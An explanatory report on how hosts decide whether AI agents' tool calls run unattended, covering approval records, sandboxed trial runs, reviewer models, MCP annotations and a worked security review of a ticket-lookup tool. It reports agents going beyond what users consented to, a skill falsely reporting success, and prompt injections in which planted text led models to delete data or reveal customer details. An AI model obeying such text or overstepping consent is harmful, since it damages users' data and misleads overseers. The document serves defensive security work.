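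OpenAI now sells one version of the session approach, Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which restricts outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, welcomed it in June 2026 because it appears to enforce the restriction with fixed rules rather than an AI model. OpenAI acknowledges that planted text can still reach the model and distort its answers. Removing the ability to send data also usually limits an agent less than removing either of the other two properties, since an agent that can't read the user's data or anything from outside has little to work with.

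### Effects beyond the approved call

Labels and patterns both describe the call that the host receives. That call can start other programs, which can start more, without another request to the host. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) followed an agent that asked to install the components needed by Vite, a popular tool for building websites. The approval record named the install command correctly. The package manager then ran a follow-up script and wrote files, and the record listed neither. In another case, the record named a call to a documentation tool, and the call also contacted a remote server. Neither case involved an attack, because the tools normally work this way.

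The researchers compared 111 approval records with what ran afterwards, using six broad kinds of effect: processes, files, environment settings, network use, containers (packaged environments that run programs separately from the rest of the computer) and MCP capabilities. Forty records left out at least one kind of effect. Adding general knowledge of what each command does reduced that number to 17, and also adding the project's configuration files, all readable before approval, reduced it to 13. In the same comparison on 11 runs from public projects, the number fell from ten to two to none.

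Many of the 111 cases were test projects built to exercise particular mechanisms, so 40 in 111 is not an estimate of how often everyday approvals fall short. An omitted effect isn't necessarily unwanted, since most developers who approve an installation expect it to write files.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on the record can always decide all of these cases correctly. Suppose two installations produce identical records, but one only writes files, which the user accepts, and the other also contacts a server, which the user would refuse. The rule must allow both with the same probability *p*, so it is right about the first with probability *p* and about the second with probability 1 − *p*, and these can't both equal 1. The same limit applies to a more capable model or a more careful person who has only the record. The only alternatives are to obtain more information,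 refuse both installations, or contain their effects so that the difference no longer matters.

To fix this, they predict the effects from the project's files and write the prediction into the approval record before anyone decides. On 17 workflows set aside for testing, this cut the number of unmentioned effects from ten to three, and the prediction matched the observed kinds of effect exactly in 13 of the 17. However, the six kinds are coarse. A record that lists "network" doesn't give the destination or what the program sent there, and those may be nearly all the user cares about.

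What an install command does, like what the test runner does, depends largely on the project's files, so an allowlist rule permitting one exact command allows more than it appears to. Similarly, a tool that can start other programs needs the session labels of every program it can start, so an unrestricted shell usually needs all three.

### Judging a call by its observed effects

If the text of a call doesn't reveal its effects, a host can first run the call somewhere harmless and see what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that does this for shell commands. Its example is "make clean", a command whose effects can't be determined by matching patterns in its text. The command asks a project to remove the files left over from building it. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another, whose instructions define "clean" differently,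 it deletes the source code and its history.

Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment, then runs the command in the original with the network disconnected and records what it does. The record is typically 62.5 kilobytes, so Caper reduces it to a report of about one kilobyte listing file changes, attempted connections, output and any reading of passwords or keys. A second model compares the report with the user's request. If the model allows the command, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason, so it can try another way.

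The team tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary request leads to a tool that deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't touch. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Without any approver, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With Caper, 7.8% did, compared with 35.3% for the best of six existing systems. Caper blocked only one of the 102 harmless twins.

In further tests on these tasks, the same second model without the report let harm through in 17.6% of dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When it predicted the effects by reading the files involved, harm fell to 3.9%, slightly below Caper's rate, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins. Observation therefore mattered most for avoiding needless blocks. This is a real gain, because users soon abandon an approver that blocks most harmless commands.

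The team had designed those tasks to hide harm from anyone who reads only the command, which favours Caper. The gap was smaller on 682 tasks from SABER, an existing collection. Harm occurred in 6.7% of these tasks with Caper, 14.8% with the best existing system and 19.7% with no approver. Agents using Caper safely completed 48.6% of tasks, against 57.4% for agents with no approver, because they more often declined or stopped to ask. Each system attempted each task only once.

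The timing of the judgement also matters. YoloFS, one of the rival systems, shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and relies on it to undo the bad ones. The agent reversed changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 35.3% still ended in harm. On SABER this approach did slightly worse than no approval, at 21.2%, because an agent can't take back a password once it has sent it.

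The main objection to Caper is that it can't fully test the actions for which people most want a prompt. Restoring a saved copy undoes changes inside the environment but can't recall an email or reverse a payment. Caper therefore cuts off the network, so it can report that a command tried to contact a server but not what would have happened next. It would not help with the recruiter's messages. It also handles only shell commands, and its final judgement comes from a language model that can misread the report.

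An observed run doesn't produce a lasting classification either. For changes inside the environment, Caper keeps the same run it inspects, so the evidence applies directly to the decision about that run. But the same command may act differently later if the files or the date have changed, and neither set of tasks included an attacker who adapts to Caper. Caper replaces the approval prompt for one call at a time, typically adding 3.2 seconds to each, and its result doesn't justify adding the command to an allowlist.

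### Judging the host's decision procedure

The remaining option is to test whatever decides whether a call runs, then rely on it for calls that nobody has reviewed. Anthropic's figures for auto mode come from this kind of test. The reviewing model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's own staff, and it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

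In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Better knowledge of tools wouldn't fix this, because the error is about what the user would accept. A narrow call pattern avoids the problem because the user has stated in advance which calls are acceptable.

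Anthropic later compared auto mode with 1,053 paid developers by replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands. Yan's participants refused about 60% of the actions nobody had requested, so human performance depends heavily on the set-up. Willison accepts that the model works better than constant prompting. He is more doubtful about a separate result, that all 720 prompt injection attempts against Anthropic's newest models failed, and wants independent confirmation.

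Confirmation is difficult because outsiders can't inspect most of these procedures. All five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried are closed-source. Of the 21 research systems they surveyed, 12 enforce their policies deterministically, so the same input always gets the same decision. An auditor can test such a rule at its boundaries and know that repeating the test will give the same result.

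AWS recommends fixed logic of this kind for deciding how risky a request is. A model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent could be manipulated into giving a low risk rating, so AWS would use a model's rating only as an input that fixed rules re-check. Anthropic does use a model as the reviewer, but shows it only the user's messages and the agent's calls, not the tools' results or the agent's explanations. As a result, the reviewer can't always distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.

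An error rate describes decisions on average. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) aims to guarantee individual decisions instead. The system runs after a tool returns a result and before the agent acts on it. It checks whether the agent's action would still be allowed if the result were slightly wrong, with "slightly" defined in advance as one mistaken category plus a small numerical error.

In one example, an agent is about to approve a transaction. A tool returns a risk score of 0.46, labelled as coming from a credit check, for which the policy allows scores up to 0.60. The score might be wrong by as much as 0.10. The label might also be wrong, and if the score came from a sanctions screen, the limit is 0.52.

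1. If only the score is wrong, it could be as high as 0.56, which is under 0.60. The transaction passes.
2. If only the source is wrong, 0.46 is under 0.52. It passes again.
3. If both are wrong, 0.56 is over 0.52, and the policy forbids the approval.

Separate checks for each kind of error would approve the transaction. CAGE tests every allowed source with the worst allowed score, finds the third case and sends the decision to a person. As with the recruiter's tools, two errors that pass separate checks can fail in combination, but here this happens within a single decision.

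The team also ran a test with a real rule, France's income ceilings for social housing, which differ by zone. They generated applications near the ceilings, and in 1,773 of them the result looked acceptable as received but would be unacceptable if both kinds of error occurred. A check of the result alone granted all 1,773, and CAGE granted none. This follows almost by definition from how the team picked the cases, so the share of decisions CAGE can still clear without a person is more informative. On data from real card transactions, the exact version of CAGE cleared 57%. Versions that learn the policy from examples cleared between 2% and 14% across the natural-traffic tests, and their guarantee covers the learned model, which may differ from the policy.

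The guarantee no longer holds when errors exceed the declared size. In the card data, a result about ten seconds old could have an error larger than that. As the team accepted older results, the share of decisions that the whole system wrongly allowed rose from 1.8% to 7.1%, although CAGE's calculations remained correct. Delattre and colleagues don't know how often such errors occur in working agents.

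A larger objection is that CAGE certifies only one decision about one structured result. It doesn't cover which tool the agent chooses, whether planted text has misled it, or the combined effect of a series of allowed actions. It also needs a policy that someone can write down or teach by example, such as a limit on a score. There is no such limit for deciding whether "clean up old branches" permits deleting the copies on a shared server, and the available evidence there is still an error rate measured on 52 cases.

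## Self-description, certification and enforcement

A host usually can't determine on its own what a tool does, whether it is judging a tool, a call pattern or a whole session. It has to rely on someone's statement about the tool, or restrict the tool so that less depends on the statement being true.

Suppose a tool reads files from a folder called "Reports". Its author can state that it never opens anything else. A security firm can read the code and agree. Or the user can run the tool in a sandbox that contains only that folder, which prevents it from opening anything else even if the author and the firm are both wrong. People might call the tool "limited to Reports" in each case, but on very different grounds.

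### Declarations and certifications

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for testing and certification from two international standards bodies, classifies an assessment by who performs it. The first party provides the product. The second party has an interest in using it, as a buyer does. The third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. Any of them can issue a statement that the product meets specified requirements. The standard calls a first party's statement a declaration and a third party's a certification, but it has no term for a second party's.

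A tool annotation is roughly a declaration, since the server supplies it. It may be weaker, because a declaration under the standard follows a review of whether the product meets the requirements, while readOnlyHint can be set to true without any review.

An employer that examines a tool before its staff use it is a second party. Its approval is a certification in the wider sense of a review by anyone other than the tool's author. It can be more useful to the staff than a third party's approval, because the employer knows which credentials the tool will have, where it will run and which effects the company accepts. A third party with thousands of users has to make assumptions about these. But the employer may want the tool badly enough to overlook a problem, which is the usual reason for preferring an independent reviewer.

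It isn't always obvious which party did the review. Under the ISO/IEC standard, a review is still first-party if the author hires a consultant to do it and controls the work. The standard also lists advertisers and promoters as examples of first parties, so a marketplace that promotes a tool and gives it a "verified" badge may be closer to the author than to an independent reviewer.

| | Who is responsible | What a host can conclude | How the conclusion can be wrong |
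|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The tool's author | The author claims that the tool behaves this way | The author lied, made a mistake or has since changed the code |
| Certification | A user's organisation or an independent reviewer | Someone else examined the tool and found that it met stated requirements | The reviewer missed something, or the host runs another version or uses other credentials |
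| Enforced limit | Whoever runs the tool | The tool can't go beyond the limit, even if its author meant it to | The limit has a flaw, or the harm happens inside it |

### What enforcement can and can't guarantee

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* that agents need enforcement because many tools now come from strangers. Attackers have already planted hundreds of malicious add-ons, disguised as ordinary automation tools, in a public collection for the agent framework OpenClaw. The paper calls for Tool Integrity, which requires the system to confine every component to its declared interface and documented behaviour while it runs. For example, the system would stop an image generator from reading the user's login keys, because its description doesn't mention them.

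No existing system fully achieves this, according to Qu and colleagues. Of the 11 defences they assessed, the six for agents in general don't address the problem because they rely on tools doing what their developers say. The five for OpenClaw address it partly. Some analyse a tool's code before installation, which can miss disguised code or behaviour that depends on circumstances. Others use a sandbox, which can't stop unwanted actions that its permissions allow. If a document converter needs the network and its sandbox allows any address, the converter can send the document anywhere.

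Even complete Tool Integrity would only ensure that a tool matches its author's description. A payment tool that pays whomever the model names would still pass. The model can also call a well-confined tool for the wrong reason or with the wrong arguments.

Declarations and enforcement work well together when the host can enforce what the author declares. If the converter's author declares the one network address it needs, the user can configure the sandbox to allow only that address. If the converter then tries to reach a different address, the call fails instead of leaking data. This works for files, network addresses and credentials, because a sandbox can restrict access to them. It doesn't work for a claim such as "only refunds customers who asked for a refund", because the sandbox can't check who asked.

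### The dispute over untrusted hints

The Model Context Protocol's designers argued about the value of declarations before releasing the first annotations in March 2025. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if a host could trust it, but asked what a host could do with a flag known to be untrustworthy. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title shown to the user. The protocol's maintainers describe the outcome as a compromise. Every annotation is a hint, hosts must treat hints as untrusted by default, and each host weighs them according to the information it has about the server.

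Hosmer's position is stronger than the compromise suggests. If an untrusted server labels a tool destructive, a host that follows the protocol's worst-case defaults would ask the user anyway. If the server labels it read-only, the host could skip the prompt only by trusting a label it has no reason to trust. An untrusted hint therefore either has no effect on the decision to prompt or isn't safe to use for it. The exception is a host that ignores the defaults and normally doesn't prompt, where an accurate warning could add a prompt.

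The compromise therefore depends heavily on how a host decides which servers to trust. An organisation that runs its own servers has good reason to believe their annotations, unlike someone who has just installed a stranger's server. According to the maintainers, most hosts ignore this difference and trust any server the user has installed. The user may have installed it only to try it out, without any view on whether its annotations were accurate.

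The maintainers now suggest asking several questions about any new annotation. One, which the maintainer Jonathan Hefner had asked about an earlier proposal, is what a host would do differently because of the annotation. Another is "Is it a hint or a contract?" If an annotation's value depends on its being true, the maintainers would treat it as a contract and move it to a part of the system that can enforce it, such as the authorisation layer or the runtime. They think hints work best when they remain useful even if some servers get them wrong.

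The readOnlyHint annotation, which labels a tool as read-only, is only a hint when a host uses it to sort a list of tools, since a wrong label wastes a few seconds of the user's time. It works as a contract when a host uses it to skip an approval prompt, because the user could lose a folder of files if the label is wrong. The MCP maintainers report that deciding when to prompt is the most common use of annotations today. They limit skipping prompts to trusted servers and advise hosts to rely on deterministic controls for their real safety guarantees.

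A certified label would still be a hint rather than a contract, because a certificate doesn't stop a tool from doing anything. But a host would have better reason to believe the label.

### How many tools have labels

Two counts from the summer of 2026 give very different impressions of how widely authors use annotations.

For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) requested the tool list of every remote server in the official MCP registry (those that run on their operator's computers and answer over the internet). Of 9,234 servers, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291. Of these tools, 74% have at least one of the four hints and 65.8% have the destructive hint. But the destructive hint means nothing for a tool that its server also labels read-only, so only 12.9% of all tools have a destructive hint that applies, and 3.1% have one that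 marks the tool as destructive.

For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly sampled 400 servers from 7,258 that users install on their own computers through npm, a package registry. He tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying any passwords. Only 195 started properly. They offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations.

| Group of tools | Number of tools | Share with no annotations |
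|---|---|---|
| Remote servers that answered (Trofimov and Novikov) | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Random draw of local servers (Afsar) | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Hand-picked servers (Afsar) | 200 | 41.5% |

The contrast is partly due to comparing different quantities. The 12.9% and 3.1% concern one hint, while the 58.8% concerns tools with no hints at all. The comparable census figure for the 58.8% is 26.0%.

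Most of the remaining difference comes from a single publisher, which runs 1,274 of the 4,838 remote servers and supplies 45% of the tools. Every one of its tools has all four hints. Without this publisher, the share of unlabelled tools rises to 47.2%. The most common combination of labels (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) falls from 39.9% of tools to 7.3%, because it was the publisher's template. Trofimov and Novikov don't speculate about the publisher's intentions, but they caution that a label's presence is weak evidence that anyone chose it. Copying a template to 44,227 tools is closer to making a single decision than to labelling each tool separately. The two figures for the destructive hint hardly change without the publisher, at 11.7% and 3.2%, so they are the more reliable part of the census.

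The last gap, between 47.2% and 58.8%, may reflect a real difference between remote and local servers, or it may be chance. In Afsar's sample, 72 servers had annotations on every tool and the other 122 had none, so the 2,766 tools in effect reflect the habits of only 194 authors. The largest server had 300 tools, so if its author had made the opposite choice, the overall figure would have moved by about 11 percentage points.

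Studies of well-known servers may understate the share of unlabelled tools. In Afsar's hand-picked group of reference servers and popular community servers, that share was 17 percentage points lower than in the random draw. Neither count weights tools by how often agents call them, so neither gives the chance that a user's next call goes to an unlabelled tool.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

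A host can use a label only if it exists, but the label also has to be right. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured something close to this by comparing what authors write about their tools with what the code does. For each tool they distinguish its function, written Φ, from its effects on its surroundings, written Ψ. Each has a claimed version, which comes from the tool's name, arguments and description, and an actual version, which comes from the code. A tool is inconsistent if

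Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act, or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim.

A tool is inconsistent with its description if its actual function differs from the claimed one, or if it has an effect that the description doesn't claim. Any difference in function counts, including a promised feature that doesn't exist. Among effects, only unclaimed ones count, by design, so a tool whose author warns that it may write a log file is consistent even if it never writes one.

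The paper's example is a tool that returns the weather for a city. The code does this, as described, but it also saves the city in a local history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The description mentions none of these extra actions, so the tool is inconsistent under the second half of the definition. The developer may have added them for an innocent purpose, such as personalised recommendations, but someone deciding whether the tool can run unattended would want to know that each call sends a message to another company.

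To apply the definition at scale, Shi and colleagues built a detector that first collects a tool's main function, the functions it calls up to three steps away, and any sensitive operations such as network requests. It then asks a language model two opposite questions: whether the description and code are consistent, and whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, a third query decides. The detector asks both questions because the model tends to agree with the wording it is given. In a check against human reviewers, the detector found 47% of the inconsistent tools with the first question alone, and all of them with the second, but with many more false alarms.

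The detector examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers and found 1,907 of them (9.93%) inconsistent. Another 2,170 had no description to compare, so the rate among the 17,030 with descriptions is 11.2%. Inconsistent tools appeared on 35% of the servers. Someone who connects five servers chosen at random would have about an 88% chance of including at least one such tool, though few people choose servers at random.

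The researchers checked 400 of the detector's results by hand, 200 it had judged inconsistent and 200 it had judged consistent. They found eight false alarms in the first group and five missed cases in the second. They report that the detector finds 97% of inconsistent tools, but that figure applies to a sample split evenly between the two verdicts. In the full collection, the detector passed about eight tools for every one it flagged. If the sample's error rates hold there, it missed 2.5% of the 15,123 tools it passed, or about 380 inconsistent tools, and raised roughly 76 false alarms. The true rate of inconsistency would then be nearer 13% than 11% of described tools, and the detector would find about 83% of the inconsistent ones. This correction is rough because it relies on only five missed cases.

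Not all inconsistencies affect safety. The most common kind, at 35% of cases, is a description that overstates what the tool can do, which often just wastes the agent's time. It becomes dangerous when the missing feature is a safeguard. One tool for placing orders on a trading exchange, for example, is described as having an approval step that doesn't exist in the code. Undeclared side effects are the main problem in about 25% of cases, or roughly 2.5% of all the tools. One PDF converter is described as working locally but uploads the file to an outside company. The 2.5% figure is probably closer to the rate of hidden effects than the overall inconsistency rate of 9.93%, but it is a low estimate because the team counted each tool under only one kind of inconsistency.

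Shi and colleagues compared code with descriptions, not with the four hints, so their figures don't measure how often readOnlyHint is wrong. A study of approval prompts provides some evidence on that.

### Who asks by default

A wrong or missing label does little harm if the user is asked before a destructive call. The host can show an approval prompt, or the server can send a question for the host to pass on to the user, which MCP calls elicitation. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined both methods in source code.

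The server sample consisted of 1,000 code repositories from the official registry, the 200 most popular and 800 chosen at random. A program picked out 1,895 tools that looked destructive, and two language models from different companies classified a sample of 366, with a third model settling disagreements. The models judged 269 to be destructive, meaning that some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send a message, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two people then checked 60 tools independently and agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58. They agreed with the models less often on which tools were destructive, and in every disagreement the models had included an action the people thought reversible or harmless. Correcting for this would remove about 12% of the tools counted as destructive.

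An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation. Of the few that ask the user through elicitation by default, most run anyway if the host can't relay the question.

Yao and colleagues chose 41 popular open-source projects as hosts, including 25 applications and 16 software development kits (SDKs), which developers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced what happens to an ordinary tool call under each host's default settings. A second agent from another company repeated the trace for 20 hosts and reached the same result each time. They also ran seven hosts against a test server, and the results matched the reading of the code except for one host's support for elicitation.

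Of the 41 hosts, 32 have no approval step by default, namely 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 SDKs. Of the other nine applications, seven prompt before ordinary calls, one decides from annotations, and one leaves the decision to a language model. These nine make up 36% of the applications, close to the 37.2% that Majeed and colleagues found in a much larger set. Twelve of the 16 SDKs let developers add an approval step, which makes the SDK result less alarming.

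Developers of MCP servers and clients often assume that the other's software will ask the user for confirmation. One mapping server's developer turned off its confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Researchers tested the consequences with four SDKs that don't ask for confirmation, planting text that called for an extra deletion. Of five low-cost models, one never carried out the deletion, and the other four did so in 479 of 960 runs.

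The team paired every destructive tool in the sample with every host and worked out whether anyone would have to approve a call. In 60.7% of the pairs with applications, nobody would. They then calculated how this would change under other rules, and how often users would be asked about tools that the program wrongly classified as destructive.

| Rule for the 25 applications | Destructive tools that run unapproved | Non-destructive tools that prompt the user |
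|---|---|---|
| Present defaults | 60.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host passes on servers' questions | 56.7% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool is annotated read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 82.6% |

Forwarding servers' questions to users achieves little because so few servers send any. Prompting users unless a tool has a reassuring label prevents most unapproved calls, but so few tools currently have such labels that users would also be prompted for most harmless tools. Some of the apparent gain would be lost because people pay less attention to prompts they see often, and the study measures only whether a prompt exists, not whether anyone reads it.

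The 60.7% figure gives each application equal weight, however many people use it, and reflects default settings that users and administrators can change, so it isn't the chance that a destructive call goes unapproved in practice. Because servers so rarely request approval, the figure mostly follows the share of applications without an approval step, which depends on the applications chosen. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the figure to 47.5%, though the team had to rely on documentation for those products.

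The 5.4% leaves out most of the destructive tools, because the program that picked out destructive-looking tools missed them. Including them raises the share to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. The 82.6% covers only harmless tools that looked dangerous, so the effect on plainly harmless tools, such as a search, is unknown. Most importantly, the study assumes that servers are honest. A malicious server could label every tool read-only, and a host following this rule would then never prompt.

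The 5.4% consists of destructive tools with reassuring labels, so it also gives a rough idea of how often such labels are misleading. Some of the labels may be correct under MCP's definitions, because Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive and the protocol's hint doesn't cover it.

This also helps to explain the 3.1% in the census. In 40 repositories where the researchers listed every tool, they judged 319 of 1,519 tools (21%) to be destructive. The samples and definitions differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many destructive tools are not labelled as destructive.

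### What certified labels could add

A rule that prompts users unless a tool has a reassuring label fails in two ways. It prompts them needlessly for the many harmless tools that lack the label, and it doesn't prompt them for some destructive tools that have it. Developers could fix the first problem by labelling more tools, but this could make the second problem worse if the new labels were inaccurate.

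In Yao and colleagues' sample, roughly 17% of the harmless tools had a reassuring label, compared with about 5% of the destructive ones. Suppose a user connects 100 tools of this kind, 80 harmless and 20 destructive. At these rates, about 14 harmless tools and one destructive tool would run unattended, and the other 85 would require approval. If tool authors applied five times as many labels in the same proportions, only 25 tools would require approval, but five destructive tools would run unattended, along with 70 harmless ones.

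Now suppose a certifier reviews all 100 tools, passes every harmless one and wrongly passes one of the 20 destructive ones. The host would prompt for only 19 tools, and the user would be exposed to one dangerous tool, as before. Certification would therefore improve the trade-off if certifiers made mistakes much less often than authors. This certifier's error rate is invented, and the authors' rates come from tools that a program selected because they looked dangerous. The example therefore illustrates the trade-off but doesn't estimate the size of the benefit.

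Certification would help more when a tool's author is dishonest, because a malicious author can set a hint but can't issue a certificate in someone else's name. A host would still have to check that the certificate was genuine and belonged to the tool it was about to run.

A certifier could also apply the same definitions to every tool, whereas tool authors may disagree about, for example, whether a paid search is read-only. The host could learn from a certified label whether the tool can run without approval under stated conditions, including the permitted arguments and credentials.

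These benefits would take time. At first, a host that trusted only certified labels would prompt for approval of every tool, even correctly labelled ones. The registry also grew from 16,548 servers in mid-July 2026 to 24,135 in late August by Afsar's count, a net increase of about 195 a day, and most servers offer several tools. A certifier would have to concentrate on widely used tools or rely on automated checks for much of the work. Shi and colleagues want registries to display the results of such checks and to reject tools whose descriptions clearly don't match their code. In their study, 183 of the 2,214 servers accounted for 60% of the inconsistent tools, which would help a certifier decide where to look first.

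Most hosts couldn't use certified labels yet. In 39 of the 41 hosts that Yao and colleagues examined, labelling a tool as destructive made no difference to whether the user saw a prompt. Thirty-two of the hosts have no approval prompt, so their makers would need to add one before certification could reduce prompts.

A host with a sandbox could use a certificate to configure the sandbox as well as to skip prompts. If the certificate for the file reader listed the "Reports" folder and no network access, the host could set the sandbox to limit the tool to that folder and block network connections. The tool would then run only under the conditions the reviewer had considered. If the reviewer had overlooked some code that contacts another computer, the connection would fail.

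## What the security review should examine

The reliability of a file reader's certificate depends on the security review, which has to test every part of the claim that the tool is safe to run unattended.

The ten steps below are ordered roughly from least to most work. Tracing the code to its author may take only minutes and can end the review. The sandbox tests come last because the tester needs a list of expected effects to compare the results with. A tool that fails a step can still run with an approval prompt, or return for review after someone fixes the problem.

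| Step | Question | Evidence | Refuse unattended execution if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Origin | Who wrote the code, and is it the code that will run? | A verified publisher, the source code and a digest of the package | Nobody can trace the package to its source |
| 2. Effects | What does a call read, write, send, start and spend? | The code, including its logging and caching | The user would object to an effect, or nobody can explain it |
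| 3. Arguments | What is the worst that a permitted value can do? | The argument format and the code that handles it | No workable limit excludes the harmful values |
| 4. Credentials | What could the tool reach if its code were hostile? | The permissions held by the system that issued the credential | The credential allows more than the job needs |
| 5. Connections | Which outside addresses does the tool contact, and who runs them? | Configuration, code and network records | The model can choose any address, or an unexplained party receives data |
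| 6. Outputs | Who can write the text that the tool returns? | The source of each returned field | Strangers can write it, and the agent can act on it harmfully without approval |
| 7. Dependencies | What other code runs during a call? | An exact list of packages and versions | The tool downloads unreviewed code when it runs |
| 8. Description | Do the description and labels match the code? | The list of effects beside the published text | The description omits an effect that matters to the user |
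| 9. Failure | What happens when a call fails or the host repeats it? | Forced timeouts, bad inputs and repeated calls | Errors expose secrets, failures look like successes or repeats do harm |
| 10. Sandbox tests | Does the running tool do anything that isn't on the list? | Records of files, programs and connections during normal and hostile calls | An unlisted effect remains |

The following hypothetical example shows how the steps work. Support staff at a broadband company ask an AI agent about customer tickets roughly 600 times a day. The agent uses a lookup tool made by a small software firm. The tool takes a ticket number or a search phrase, runs on the broadband company's own computers, and fetches tickets from an outside helpdesk service. The staff want the tool to run unattended, and a security engineer at the company reviews version 3.2.0.

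### Origin, effects and arguments

The engineer builds the package from the firm's public source code and confirms that it matches the one the staff will install. She also checks the name, because a nearly identical name may belong to someone else's package. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent made this mistake during tests of agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads when a task needs them. The agent confused the ClawHub registry with a package called clawdhub and installed the package. Some of the package's code ran before it crashed.

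The engineer reads the lookup tool's code and finds that each call sends a request to the helpdesk, saves a copy of the ticket on disk for an hour and adds a line to a local log. The tool's description mentions only the request. The saved copies contain customers' addresses, so she puts them in a folder that only the tool can open. The log records search phrases, which the model may have based on a private conversation. Anthropic bars software in its directory from collecting conversation data it doesn't need, even for logging.

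The search phrase is a bigger problem because the tool passes it straight to the helpdesk's search system, where one broad phrase can return thousands of tickets. The engineer permits only an eight-digit ticket number instead, which also keeps search phrases out of the log. The host must check this limit on every call. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* warns that teams often validate what users type but not what the model generates, because they assume a model can't produce malformed values.

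Some tools accept such a wide range of arguments that no simple limit works. Anthropic rejects any directory submission in which a single tool accepts both read and write requests, even if its description explains which are safe, and the developer has to split it into separate tools. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* similarly forbid a generic tool that can perform operations the developer hasn't listed individually for review.

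### Credentials and connections

The firm's set-up guide calls for an administrator's key to the helpdesk. The tool's code only reads tickets, but the key would also let it delete them or export the whole customer list. The engineer refuses to approve the tool with this key. The company instead issues a key that can only read the general support queue. She tests it by trying to delete a dummy ticket and to open one from the legal queue, and both attempts fail.

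The key's narrow access limits the damage if the engineer has misread the code, but everyone who uses the agent shares the key. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends passing the user's identity along with each call so that the system behind the tool can apply that user's restrictions. This helpdesk doesn't support that, so a trainee can see every ticket the key can read. The engineer therefore excludes queues that only some staff may see from the key's access. AWS also suggests first running new access rules against live traffic in log-only mode, to see what they would block before enforcing them.

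The tool's configuration lists one outside address, the helpdesk's, and the company already has a contract covering the data held there. The review would be harder if the tool ran on an outside firm's computers. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* calls for closer review of remote servers, covering their authentication, data handling and network exposure. The engineer could still test such a server from outside, but she usually couldn't read its code or record what it did with a ticket. Her approval would depend more on what the operator told her and on how little data the tool received.

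### Outputs, dependencies and description

Customers write the tickets, so anyone who can open one can give the model text to read. Changing the tool's code can't fix this, because the staff need to read what customers wrote. The tool also returns private data, so it supplies two parts of the dangerous combination of untrusted text, private data and outward communication. The engineer adds a condition that once the agent has looked up a ticket, a person must approve any call that sends information outside the company or changes a customer's account.

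The lookup tool relies on 38 other packages, each fixed at an exact version. One has a reported flaw in how it handles images, but the tool never opens an image, so the reviewer notes the flaw and continues. A list of reported flaws helps her find mistakes in a package, but it doesn't show what the package does on purpose, and she has no time to read the code of all 38.

Next she compares the published description with her list of effects, because about one tool in ten failed this check in Shi and colleagues' study. The firm agrees to mention the saved copies and the log. The tool is labeled read-only, which is accurate for the tickets but debatable overall because the tool also saves files. Her approval will list the effects, so it won't depend on how the tool's author interprets the label.

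### Errors, repeats and sandbox tests

When an unattended tool fails, the agent and its supervisors should be able to tell. When Hossain and colleagues tested a browser skill whose main program was missing, the skill reported success on all ten tasks, leaving a false record. Error messages can also reveal too much. AWS describes poorly controlled systems whose error messages give the agent internal addresses and database details.

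The lookup tool does better. It returns a plain error for an unknown ticket, and when the helpdesk is offline, it returns the saved copy with the time it was saved. Repeating a call only fetches the ticket again. For tools with lasting effects, OpenAI asks developers to make repeats safe where possible or to say when repeats aren't safe.

The engineer then runs the tool in a sandbox with invented tickets and a dummy key, recording every file it opens and every connection it attempts. The test includes ordinary calls, calls with letters in the ticket number, and calls that fetch a ticket containing instructions for the agent to reveal other customers' details. The tool rejects the invalid numbers and returns the hostile ticket unchanged, as it should. The approval condition, not this test, covers whether the model would follow the ticket's instructions.

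On the twentieth call, the tool tries to contact an address that isn't on the engineer's list. After every twenty calls, one of the 38 packages sends an analytics company usage statistics that include the last customer's email address. The firm says it didn't know. The engineer could block the connection in the sandbox and approve the tool, but the data would leak if a colleague later ran it without the sandbox. She refuses to approve the tool until the firm removes the analytics call.

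The firm removes the analytics call in version 3.2.1. The reviewer reads the changes and repeats the tests with 200 calls, none of which contacts an unexpected address. The tests could still have missed a report sent every 500 calls, so the number of clean tests matters too. The tool passes with the narrower key and without the analytics call.

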